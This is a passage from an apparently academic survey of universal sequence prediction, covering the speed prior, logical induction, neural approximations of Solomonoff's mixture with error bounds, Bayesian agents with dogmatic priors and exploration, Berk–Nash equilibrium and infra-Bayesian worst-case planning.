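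Unlike M, S is computable, because everything after phase i can add at most 2^(−i) to S(x). A program can stop once this bound is small enough relative to the total it has already found. The running time is roughly 1/S(x) divided by the permitted relative error. It grows only polynomially on a sequence with a polynomial-time program, but the constant factor can be as large as 2^(2ℓ), or 2²⁰⁰ for the 100-bit program. On an arbitrary string of n bits, it can take more than 4ⁿ steps.

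No algorithm can compute S in polynomial time in general. If one could, the diagonal loop would also print its sequence in polynomial time. S would then lose at least one bit per symbol on that sequence, contradicting the bound, which limits its total loss there to a multiple of log n.

Filan, Leike and Hutter studied the predictions of Schmidhuber's prior in 2016 and proposed a variant that gives a program the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t. If μ is random but its probabilities are easy to calculate, a fast program can decode x from about log(1/μ(x)) input bits. The variant therefore assigns x at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n, and its excess log loss grows only like log n. Each input bit counts twice in Schmidhuber's prior, so the same argument shows only that this prior assigns x at least about μ(x)². Filan and colleagues left open whether it predicts random sources well.

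Their variant takes longer to compute. Programs that run for more than T steps contribute at most 1/T in total, but the calculation has to check those that run for T steps or fewer, and there may be around 2^T of them. The running time is exponential on a sequence with a polynomial-time program and doubly exponential in general.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, the source of Kosoy's betting-market method, in 2016. Every day, the learner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement, including statements about what a program will print. Traders buy and sell at those prices, and a separate process gradually proves which statements are true. A trader *exploits* the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The learner must set prices that no trader with a polynomial-time daily strategy can exploit.

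Suppose an efficient program can compute each bit of a sequence, but the price of a ticket on the correct bit keeps falling below 90 cents. A trader can buy one ticket at such a price, wait until it pays a dollar, and then buy another. The trader never risks more than 90 cents and gains at least 10 cents on each ticket. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader's profits would be unlimited, so the price must eventually stay at or above 90 cents. The same holds for any other threshold below a dollar.

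Garrabrant and colleagues construct prices that meet the requirement for all efficient traders at once. A fixed-point argument, like the one used for Kosoy's forecaster, shows that such prices exist each day. The algorithm that finds them is computable but uses brute-force search. There is also no bound on how long the prices may stay wrong, because a trader with a long program may start with very little money.

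The requirement makes no assumption about the source of the data, so it applies to the diagonal sequence. Let the n-th bit be 1 exactly when the learner's price on day n for "the n-th bit is 1" is below 1/2. The prices then approach 1/2. The learner still loses about one bit per symbol, as Putnam's argument implies, but no efficient trader can profit from this, because traders' purchases must change gradually with the price and so cannot have a sharp cut-off at 1/2. The weights in Kusum's calibration theorem must also change gradually.

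### The same sequence under each method

The differences are easiest to compare on one example, a million bits that a 100-bit program prints in n² steps:

| Method | Guarantee for the first million bits | Computing time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Log loss of at most 100 bits | Not computable | Computability |
| Two-part MDL over all programs | None of use, since the error bound is of order 2¹⁰⁰ | Not computable | Speed of convergence |
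| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Log loss of at most about 240 bits | Possibly more than 2²⁴⁰ steps | Computing time, and sources with slow programs |
| Context-tree weighting | Nearly as good as the best tree, which may be no better than guessing | D + 1 small updates per bit | Breadth of class |
| Logical induction | None for any fixed number of bits | Computable by brute-force search | Any rate of convergence |

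Restricting MDL to a finite list makes it computable, but a list of all 100-bit programs has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Context-tree weighting is the only method in the table that would finish on a real computer.

### Prediction with limited computing time

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that better algorithms could make the speed prior practical. If *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, a fast program can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. With a 256-bit seed, M loses at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. A fast predictor loses close to one bit per symbol for as long as the generator remains secure, because finding the seed takes too long, even though the source itself is efficiently computable.

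In the opposite direction, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that sequences can be predicted efficiently if *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* can be estimated efficiently. This quantity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. Efficient estimation is impossible if secure pseudorandom generators exist, because it would distinguish their outputs, which have short, fast programs, from random strings, which almost never do.

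*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids this obstacle by predicting only the labels in the data. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and guesses its label. The inputs come from an unknown process that some program can simulate in polynomial time, and they may depend on one another in any way. The labels follow a fixed rule from a known class of *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For every such process, a single algorithm's regret per round becomes negligible as T grows, even when the inputs themselves are impossible to predict.

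The algorithm draws sample runs from a universal simulator, which in a certain sense dominates all polynomial-time processes. If it draws N runs, and KL is the divergence of the simulator from the true process, the expected regret is at most a constant times

d log T + dT/N + d·KL + KL·T/log(1 + N/T).

The last term takes the most computation to reduce. If KL is 20, reducing it to a tenth of an error per round takes about 2²⁰⁰ sample runs for each round, ignoring the constant. Voitovych and colleagues prove that the trade-off between the number of samples and the quality of the simulator is essentially unavoidable. If the number of samples is polynomial in T, the regret per round still tends to zero, but only at a rate of about KL/log T.

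Limiting the computing time of the rule to be learned can also improve a guarantee for M. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) studies sequences in which a computable rule fixes only some of the bits. Lattimore and colleagues found that M can fail in this case. The paper bounds the sum of the squared error probabilities on the fixed bits, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. For classification rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, the bound grows only polynomially.

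Voitovych and colleagues' result requires the true labelling rule to be in the class. They show that if the rule can be arbitrary, the regret may grow in proportion to T, even with a perfect simulator and for some classes of VC dimension 1. A simulator that can continue from the data seen so far would reduce the regret to order √(dT(1 + KL)). But if one-way functions exist, the universal simulator cannot continue from the data efficiently. Simulators with this ability are available for some narrower families of processes, including certain linear systems with random noise. For these families, the learner can compete with the best rule in the class even when the class lacks the true one.

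## What is lost when a learned predictor only comes close to the ideal mixture

A neural network can do most of a mixture's computation during training. Researchers train it on sequences from many sources, and afterwards it forecasts new sequences without running any candidate programs. With perfect training, its forecasts would equal those of the Bayesian mixture of the training sources. Real training is imperfect, and the network's forecasts may be very close to the mixture's on average but badly wrong for some rare source.

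### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose each training sequence comes from a source ν, picked at random with probability w(ν), and the network sees only the sequence. The training data then follow the mixture ξ = Σ w(ν) ν. Over n symbols, the average log loss of a predictor ρ is

(average log loss of ξ itself) + D_n(ξ, ρ).

The first term is the same for every predictor, so training can reduce only the second term, the divergence of ρ from ξ. This divergence is zero when ρ equals ξ.

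For example, if half the training sequences come from the 0.4 coin and half from the 0.7 coin, the best possible network makes the same forecasts as the mixture of the two. Training makes its forecasts depend on earlier tosses in the same way as Bayesian updating, so its parameters can stay fixed while it processes a sequence. Machine-learning researchers call this *in-context learning*. The network also has the same faults as the mixture, such as settling on 0.4 when the real coin is fair.

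Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024) used random programs as the data sources to make the target close to Solomonoff's mixture M. No program can calculate M's forecasts, but drawing a sample from M only requires running a universal machine on random input. Since some programs never stop, the researchers halted each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. When a program produced fewer than 256 symbols, they left the missing ones out of the loss, which makes the target a time-limited version of the rescaled M.

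The paper also proves that the random input need not consist of fair coin flips. Under mild conditions, any computable distribution that can produce every program still gives a universal mixture. The distribution chosen in the paper yielded 137 times as many programs with interesting output. This gain still depends on assumptions, because changing the distribution has the same effect as changing the universal machine.

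### What trained networks have achieved

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The most successful were Transformers, the type used in current language models, and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory at each step.

One of the three experiments allows comparison with an exact optimum, because its sources are Markov models with contexts of varying length, for which context-tree weighting computes the ideal mixture. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer matched the ideal mixture's average regret, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best.

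For random programs, the optimum is unknown. The networks did better than an upper bound based on the length of the program behind each sequence, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call this bound rather loose. Regret rose with program length. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on fifteen algorithmic tasks they had not been trained on, such as reversing a string.

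The theory does not explain that last result. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that fitting the training sequences does not determine how a network behaves on any other sequence, so success there must come partly from the network's own bias. They cite evidence that wide networks favour functions that much narrower networks could also compute. It is unknown whether this amounts to a preference for short programs in general.

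Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) suggest that in-context learning in large language models may be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the log-loss objective does not rank hypotheses by program length. In the 2024 experiments, the program generator supplied that ranking. A network trained on text has no such generator, so log loss draws it towards the mixture of whatever sources produced the text.

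*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) trained a Transformer on synthetic data, made by passing random characters through LSTMs with random weights, sometimes several in succession. Without any training on real data, the Transformer beat chance on all six real test sets, and larger versions did better. On some of the sets, it did worse than a simple Markov model that learned from the sequence being predicted.

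Bloem also proves that n passes through random networks give a mixture that dominates the output of a universal machine stopped after about n steps, but the fraction in the dominance inequality shrinks exponentially with n. If one random network in a thousand carried out each required step, a source that needed 100 steps would have an effective prior weight of about 2^(−1000).

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replaced the fixed distribution over programs with a second network that proposes programs for the learner to train on. They rewarded this network for programs whose output would push the learner's parameters further along the path of its recent training, because rewarding hard sequences would have favoured programs that print random bytes. The learner's loss on text, images, music and speech fell steadily during training, and the learner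 became able to reverse strings and add numbers from examples in its context. Learners trained on a fixed Solomonoff-style prior over the same programs improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning.

Samples from a fixed prior can miss rare sources. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior and found none that printed a Fibonacci or geometric sequence (modulo 256). The proposing network found both kinds within 512 rounds. The networks tested had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train. They also stress that no amount of synthetic training can supply facts about a particular world.

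### How a small average gap can hide a large error

None of these experiments measures how far a network can deviate from the mixture on a single source. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, named imperfect training as an open problem for the Bayesian account. Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng address it in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They assume that the learned predictor ρ is within η bits of the mixture ξ, meaning D_n(ξ, ρ) ≤ η for every n, and ask how well ρ predicts a source μ with prior weight w.

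Their bound follows from dominance. Since ξ gives every history at least w times the probability that μ gives it, an error that is small on average under ξ can be at most 1/w times as large under μ:

Σ_t E_μ[ Σ_a (ξ(a|past) − ρ(a|past))² ] ≤ (1/w) Σ_t E_ξ[ Σ_a (ξ(a|past) − ρ(a|past))² ] ≤ (η/w) ln 2.

The second inequality is the one between squared error and divergence that also gives Solomonoff's convergence theorem. By that theorem's argument, ξ's own total squared error under μ is at most log(1/w) ln 2. The square roots of such totals obey the triangle inequality, as distances do, so

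total squared error of ρ ≤ ln 2 · (√log(1/w) + √(η/w))².

Li and Teng also give a simpler bound, 1.10 · (log(1/w) + η/w), where 1.10 is rounded. With w = 2^(−20), the exact mixture's total error is at most about 14. For a predictor within η = 0.01 bits of it, the simpler bound is about 11,500 and the sharper one about 7,900. Almost all of this comes from η/w, which is 10,486.

Li and Teng construct predictors that do this badly, so no better proof could remove that term. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence z, and let y be a prefix of z with probability q under the mixture. Let ρ match the mixture everywhere except at the N steps along z that follow y, where it gives each bit probability 1/2. Each changed step adds at most one bit to the divergence when it is reached, and a sequence drawn from the mixture reaches it with probability at most q. The changes therefore add at most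 qN bits, so N can be as large as η/q.

When the data come from the source that prints z, the predictor makes every one of the changed forecasts, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error. With q = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, 10,485 forecasts can be changed, and the total squared error is then about 5,200, not far below the upper bound.

The probability q is at least w, because the source alone contributes w to it. If q is close to w, the exact mixture gives the source nearly all the posterior weight after y, and ρ discards that information. For the universal mixture, Li and Teng find that infinitely many sources have a beginning for which q is within a constant factor of w. The error can therefore be of order η · 2^(K(μ)), which is exponential in program length, like the error bound for MDL.

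At the sequence lengths used in practice, an even smaller gap allows the same damage. Suppose sequences have 256 symbols and y takes up the first 20. Spoiling all 236 remaining forecasts adds at most 0.0002 bits to the average log loss. A test on 6,000 sequences drawn from the mixture would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including one that begins with y.

A predictor whose divergence from the universal mixture is finite still has finite total error, so it converges to the truth for every computable source. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can converge for every such source, so the divergence of any computable predictor from the universal mixture grows without limit as sequences get longer. For a real network, the theorems are useful only up to a fixed length, or for a mixture over a more limited class.

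### Averages and changes of prior

The excess error is much smaller if we average it over sources using the training weights. Li and Teng prove that the average excess error of ρ over ξ is at most η ln 2, or 0.007 when η is 0.01. The spoiled source above fits within this limit because its excess of about 5,200, multiplied by its weight of 2^(−20), adds only 0.005 to the average.

The proof uses the fact that ξ's forecast is the posterior-weighted average of the sources' forecasts. The mean squared distance from a set of points to any other point equals their variance plus the squared distance from that point to their mean. Here the points are the sources' forecasts, so at each step the variance is ξ's own error and the second term is the squared difference between ξ and ρ. The result also holds for KL divergence but fails for the squared Hellinger distance, for which the mixture is not always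 the best predictor on average.

A user's tasks rarely come in the same proportions as the training data. Let the test prior give each source at most C times its training weight. The average error then exceeds that of the ideal mixture for the test prior by at most

ln 2 · (√log C + √(Cη))².

| C | Bound if training were perfect | Bound for η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
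| 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 27.7 |
| 2²⁰ | 13.9 | about 7,900 |

The last row covers a test on a single source of weight 2^(−20). For a test on a family of related sources, in their original proportions, C is 1 divided by the family's total weight. No Fibonacci programs appeared among 164 million samples, which suggests that such programs have a total weight below about 1 in 50 million under the fixed prior of Cowsik and colleagues. With η = 0.01, the bound for that family is over 300,000, but the squared error over their 4,096-byte context can't exceed 8,192. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for this family, which may partly explain why fixed sampling worked poorly.

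Li and Teng conclude that designers should give important but rare families more weight in training. If a tenth of the training sequences come from the chosen family and the rest from the original mixture, the bound is 3.2 for that family and 0.17 for the original sources. This assumes that the network comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture and that someone knows in advance which family will matter. The network can still do much worse on individual members of the family than on the family average.

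The choice of universal machine also matters more when the mixture is only approximated. If a translator between two machines takes c bits, a source's weights on the two machines can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. For an exact mixture, this difference adds a loss of order c bits. For an approximation, the bound on the loss is of order c + 4^c · η, which is around ten billion bits for a 20-bit translator and η = 0.01.

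Two other remedies change the objective. If training sequences are labeled by task type, a designer can minimize the largest gap across types instead of the average gap. Without labels, the designer can minimize the average of a higher power of each sequence's log loss. An extra loss of 10,000 bits on one sequence in a million adds 0.01 to the average loss, but at least 100 to the average squared loss. With power p, the term η/w becomes (η/w)^(1/p), where η now measures the gap in the new objective. The bound also gains a term of order log n. Li and Teng present both remedies as first attempts and report no experiments with them.

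### A finite number of training sequences

The discussion so far has taken η as given. In practice it has three causes: the best network of the chosen design may differ from the mixture, the optimizer may not find that network, and the training sample is finite. Li and Teng prove that the probability that the finite sample adds more than a given amount to the divergence falls exponentially with the number m of training sequences.

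The expected divergence can nevertheless be infinite for every m. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once per sequence, and the learner can choose only between "always 0" and a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/4. With probability 2^(−m), all m training tosses are 0 and the learner picks "always 0", which has infinite log loss if a 1 appears. Squared error avoids this because it is at most 2 per step. Its expected average excess is at most the sum of the contributions from the first two causes plus A·n·e^(−bm), where A and b depend on the mixture and n.

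Convergence can be very slow even though the rate is exponential. In the proof, b is proportional to the square of the smallest positive probability that the mixture gives to any sequence of length n. If all binary sequences of 256 symbols are possible, that probability is at most 2^(−256), and the term stays large until m reaches about 2⁵¹². Grau-Moya and colleagues used about 2²⁶ sequences. A sharper proof might improve the rate, but this one does not explain why their networks worked. It also assumes that test sequences are no longer than the training ones. The Transformers failed on longer sequences, and Li and Teng leave that case as an open problem.

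### Sources with no weight in the training mixture

If the true source has prior weight zero, η/w is infinite and the theorems give no guarantee. Experimental results for such cases are mixed. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small Transformers can compress several kinds of data well after training on them but, unlike large foundation models, generally transfer weakly to other kinds.

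The exact mixture keeps its regret bound even when the source is outside the class, but an approximation can lose this guarantee entirely. Li and Teng do not discuss this, but their construction extends to the mixture of the 0.4 and 0.7 coins. A predictor ρ can copy this mixture, except that after the first 1,000 tosses it gives heads a probability of 0.9 whenever between 48 and 52 per cent of the tosses so far were heads. After that many tosses, the training coins are very unlikely to produce such a share, and the chance shrinks exponentially with further tosses. The changes therefore add less than 0.0001 bits to the average log loss, for sequences of any length.

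A fair coin's share of heads eventually stays within that range. From then on, ρ always forecasts 0.9, and its loss averages 1.74 bits per toss, compared with 1.03 for the 0.4 coin. Its regret against that coin therefore grows by about 0.71 bits per toss forever, while the exact mixture's regret never exceeds one bit. There is no reason to think ordinary training would produce this particular fault, but training would hardly penalize it, and a test on sequences from the two training coins would almost certainly not reveal it.

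We can recover part of the guarantee by combining the network with an exact mixture over a smaller class, such as context-tree weighting. If each starts with half the weight, the combination loses at most one bit more in total than the better of the two. It keeps the network's advantage on familiar sources and has low regret against every tree of limited depth, even when the data come from a source that neither the network nor the trees can describe.

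## Whether the guarantees hold when predictions affect the data

A mixture's regret bound holds on every sequence, including one that depends on the mixture's own forecasts. Suppose a traffic service uses a mixture to forecast a jam on a bridge, and drivers respond by taking the tunnel. The bound still limits how far the service's log loss can exceed a rival forecaster's on the traffic that occurred. But if drivers had followed the rival's forecasts, the traffic would have been different, and the bound does not compare the service's loss with what the rival's loss would have been on that traffic.

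This gap matters most to a learner that chooses actions. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The mixture still weights environments by how well they predicted the percepts, but the policy determines which of their predictions the learner can check.

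### Untried actions

Leike proves that if the true environment has positive prior weight, then under any policy, the mixture's estimate of the expected reward from continuing with that policy converges to the true value with probability 1. The proof applies Blackwell and Dubins's result on merging of opinions to the history that the policy produces. The theorem doesn't cover other policies, so a learner can correctly predict the results of its own actions and still be permanently wrong about what other actions would lead to.

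*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example with two actions. A safe action yields a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. The other yields a reward of 1 with probability 9/10, but the learner's model puts this probability at 1/10. The learner therefore takes the safe action, whose reward probability the model has exactly right, and gives up 0.4 in expected reward. If it faces the same choice again, it repeats the mistake, because only the other action could produce evidence against the model.

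A learner that plans ahead may still try the other action, depending on its prior, because the information could be useful later. Leike constructs a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI, the agent that plans with a universal mixture, follow almost any given computable policy. For each environment, this prior adds a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the copies start with 99 per cent of the weight, they keep that share while the agent follows the policy, because each environment and its copy assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. The expected value of deviating is then at most 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward at every step. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from following it.

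The problem remains with a less perverse prior. Leike restates a theorem by Laurent Orseau that if a class contains every computable environment, then for any Bayes-optimal policy, some environment in the class leaves the agent 1/2 below the best achievable value at every step from some point on. In the proof, a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2, and each test of the alternative brings a stretch of zero rewards, so the agent eventually stops testing. Another computable environment behaves the same way up to that point, but then the alternative starts giving a reward of 1, which the agent never discovers.

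Random exploration avoids this. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for it for a number of steps, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in every environment in the class. But the exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that sticks to the first action loses about one unit of reward, while Thompson sampling with a fresh draw at each step loses about 500.

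No exploration strategy helps if a mistake is permanent. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is better before acting. Every policy then loses at least half the available reward, on average, in one of the two possible environments. Leike therefore proves that the average regret per step tends to zero only for environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes, under further conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards.

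### Environments that contain the learner

All these results assume that the true environment is in the class. This assumption usually fails for a learner inside the world it predicts, because its percepts depend on its own forecasts, through its actions and other agents' reactions to them. A hypothesis that predicts the percepts exactly therefore has to compute those forecasts, but a Bayesian learner generally needs more computing power than the hypotheses it averages. For instance, M is not computable, so no computable environment can contain an agent that uses M.

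Leike illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only opponents who cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any prior over these policies has the same form, so two such players can predict each other. Each player's prior can then contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive weight to the policy the other player actually follows. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class, so the priors no longer contain a grain of truth.

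Reflective oracles restore realizability, the condition that the true environment is in the model class. Leike proves that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all environments computable with that oracle. The class therefore includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

A grain of truth doesn't solve the problem of untried actions, though. In the game of matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the second always plays heads, either could win every round by changing policy. Dogmatic priors can keep both from changing, even though their forecasts of play under their current policies converge to the truth. Agents that explore enough, such as Thompson samplers, do better. Leike proves that the probability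 that each is playing within any fixed distance of a best response tends to 1.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the learner also predicts its own actions. Its hypotheses, called *universes*, describe the learner and its environment together. The convergence results again assume a grain of truth, and the paper uses reflective oracles to provide one for a class that includes every computable universe.

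Under this assumption, the agents' play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is nearly optimal given the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself can then cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. But the agent may never test its beliefs about what would happen if it took the actions it avoids.

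### Planning with an approximate mixture

Li and Teng showed that a network trained to imitate a mixture can be close to it on average and still be badly wrong about a rare source. Suwandi extends their analysis to a network whose forecasts guide a planner. During training, a *behaviour policy* chooses the actions, and the network comes within η bits of the mixture on average over an episode. A different policy then uses the network.

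The new policy may often reach situations that were rare in training. For each history and next action, we can compare its probability under the new policy with its probability under the behaviour policy, when percepts come from the mixture. Let κ be the largest ratio. If the true environment has prior weight w, the total squared error of the forecasts is at most

2 ln 2 · (log(1/w) + κη/w).

With w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, the bound on total error is about 14,600 when the two policies are the same and about 1.45 million when κ is 100. An episode's total error cannot exceed twice its number of steps, so the theorem guarantees nothing for episodes of ordinary length.

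The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. The factor 1/w applies in full only if the history has identified the environment before the forecast. If all the environments look alike until the last percept, the approximation error depends on κ and η but not on w. But Suwandi also proves that the worst case occurs within a single universal mixture. For one fixed pair of policies, infinitely many computable environments μ allow an excess error of order κη · 2^(K(μ)).

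Planning makes these errors more likely to matter, because a planner looks for high predicted rewards. In another of Suwandi's examples, here with 20 binary choices, a reward of 0 or 1 follows the last choice. The probability that the reward is 1 is 1/4 after twenty zeros and 1/2 after any other sequence, but the network predicts 3/4 for twenty zeros. If the behaviour policy chooses at random, twenty zeros come up about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average log loss. The planner, however, picks twenty zeros every time, and its expected reward is 1/4 lower than it would be with any other sequence.

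For total rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi gives a bound that doesn't require κ to be finite. Call a situation poorly covered if the new policy reaches it more than c times as often as the behaviour policy does, and let δ be the probability that an episode enters one. The network's estimate of the policy's value then differs from the mixture's by at most

δ + √(0.35 · cη).

For c = 10, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.02, this comes to about 0.08. To bound the planner's loss, we add this quantity for the policy it chose, the same quantity for the best policy, and the gap between the network's estimated value for the chosen policy and its highest estimate for any policy. The best policy here is the best under the mixture, not necessarily the best in the true environment. In the safe-action example, the best policy always takes an action that never occurred in training, so δ is 1 and the bound is useless.

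### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists study learners whose models of their own actions' effects are all wrong. Berk's theorem identifies the hypotheses nearest to a fixed source, but here the source of the data changes with the learner's behaviour. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo therefore defined *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016. For a single learner, it consists of a strategy, possibly random, and a belief that meet two conditions:

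1. The strategy is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the truth, measured on the data that the strategy produces.

For example, suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between actions A and B and is certain that one of them pays off more often than the other. In fact they are equally poor:

| | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays |
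|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Truth | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Always choosing A is not an equilibrium, because the results of A fit the second hypothesis exactly, and that hypothesis recommends B. Always choosing B fails for the same reason. The only equilibrium is to choose each action half the time and give the two hypotheses equal weight. The learner then expects to be paid half the time but is paid only 40 per cent of the time.

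Bayesian updating produces this behaviour in the long run. Each payment multiplies by 1.5 the odds for the hypothesis that favours the chosen action, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Failures are more common, so the odds keep returning to even. If the learner breaks ties at random, the odds favour one hypothesis by more than 10 to 1 only about 11 per cent of the time in the long run. When a learner merely watched a fair coin and had two equally wrong hypotheses, the odds drifted further and further from even. Here the learner's choices prevent that drift, but they don't reveal that both hypotheses are wrong.

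An untested false belief can also be an equilibrium. If a learner thinks that the risky action probably yields 1/10 but might yield 9/10, it may always choose the safe action. Both hypotheses predict the safe action's results equally well, so the second condition excludes neither.

Esponda and Pouzo proved, under certain conditions, that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. Behaviour need not settle, however. In 1991 Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist whose price keeps cycling. Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto showed in 2021 how to track the long-run share of each action with a generalized differential equation. In the same year, Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved that behaviour can settle on a single action only if that action meets a stricter condition than equilibrium. Roughly, the action must be optimal under each of the nearest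 hypotheses that the data can distinguish, because the posterior may swing between them. These results describe a misspecified learner's long-run behaviour but do not show how to make that behaviour good.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, aims for a guarantee on rewards. An incomplete model leaves some features of the environment open, so a policy has a range of possible expected rewards under that model. The theory scores the policy by the lowest of these. The learner's regret against a model is the highest score any policy achieves under it minus the learner's own score. If this regret is small for every model on a list, the learner's expected reward will be close to or above the highest score achievable under any correct model on the list, however the rest of the environment behaves.

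Exp3, an older algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues designed for repeated choices among k actions, has this kind of bound. It picks actions at random, favouring those that have given high rewards. Over n steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, its expected total reward is at most √(2nk ln k) below that of the best fixed action, even if an opponent sets the rewards. Suppose a correct incomplete model implies that one of two actions has an expected reward of at least 0.8 at every step, whatever has happened before. Over a million steps, Exp3's expected total is then at least 800,000 minus about 1,700, although no hypothesis describes how the opponent chooses the rewards.

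The argument does not carry over to actions with lasting effects, because a single choice can ruin the outcomes of all later ones. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. In their setting, each decision has a convex set of possible outcome distributions, and an opponent may choose among them at every step.

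One objection is that this worst-case rule is needlessly pessimistic. Suppose the only model of an action puts its expected reward somewhere between 0.4 and 1, while another action gives a certain reward of 0.45. The rule chooses the second action, and this choice counts as zero regret even if the first action's expected reward is really 0.9. A defender can answer that averaging over the range would require a prior over the values in it, which an incomplete model deliberately omits. Adding a correct model that guarantees 0.8 for the first action would also require the learner to discover that this action is better, but someone has to supply that model.

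The missing probability of semimeasures bears on this dispute. M loses probability to programs that stop producing output, and a planner has to decide what value to assign to the missing part. Suwandi, Wyeth and Hutter distinguish two interpretations. The missing probability may be the chance that the history ends, for instance with the agent's death, or it may represent ignorance about how the history continues. Under the second, a semimeasure is an incomplete model, compatible with every measure that gives each string at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

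Suppose the mixture gives one action a 0.5 chance of a reward of 1 and a 0.2 chance of a reward of 0, with the remaining 0.3 of the probability missing. A second action has an expected reward of 0.6 and no missing probability.

| Treatment of the missing 0.3 | Value of the first action | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| The history ends without a reward | 0.50 | Second |
| The worst reward, 0, follows | 0.50 | Second |
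| A middling reward, 1/2, follows | 0.65 | First |
| Rescale the other probabilities | 0.71 | First |

The first two rows agree because zero is the lowest reward. An agent that treats missing probability as death therefore acts as if it assumed the worst about whatever its programs leave unspecified. If the lowest reward were −1, the worst-case value would fall to 0.2, but the value under the first interpretation would stay at 0.5.

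Not knowing how the data will continue is no reason in itself to expect the worst continuation. Rescaling treats the missing probability as unassigned and shares it among the outcomes that the remaining programs predict. It also helps in forecasting, because rescaled M learns the repeated bits that M can fail to learn. An agent cannot steer what it cannot predict, so events outside its models will probably turn out worse than those it has planned. That is a reason to value the missing part below the outcomes the agent would choose, as in the third row, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst unless an opponent controls the events that the models don't predict.
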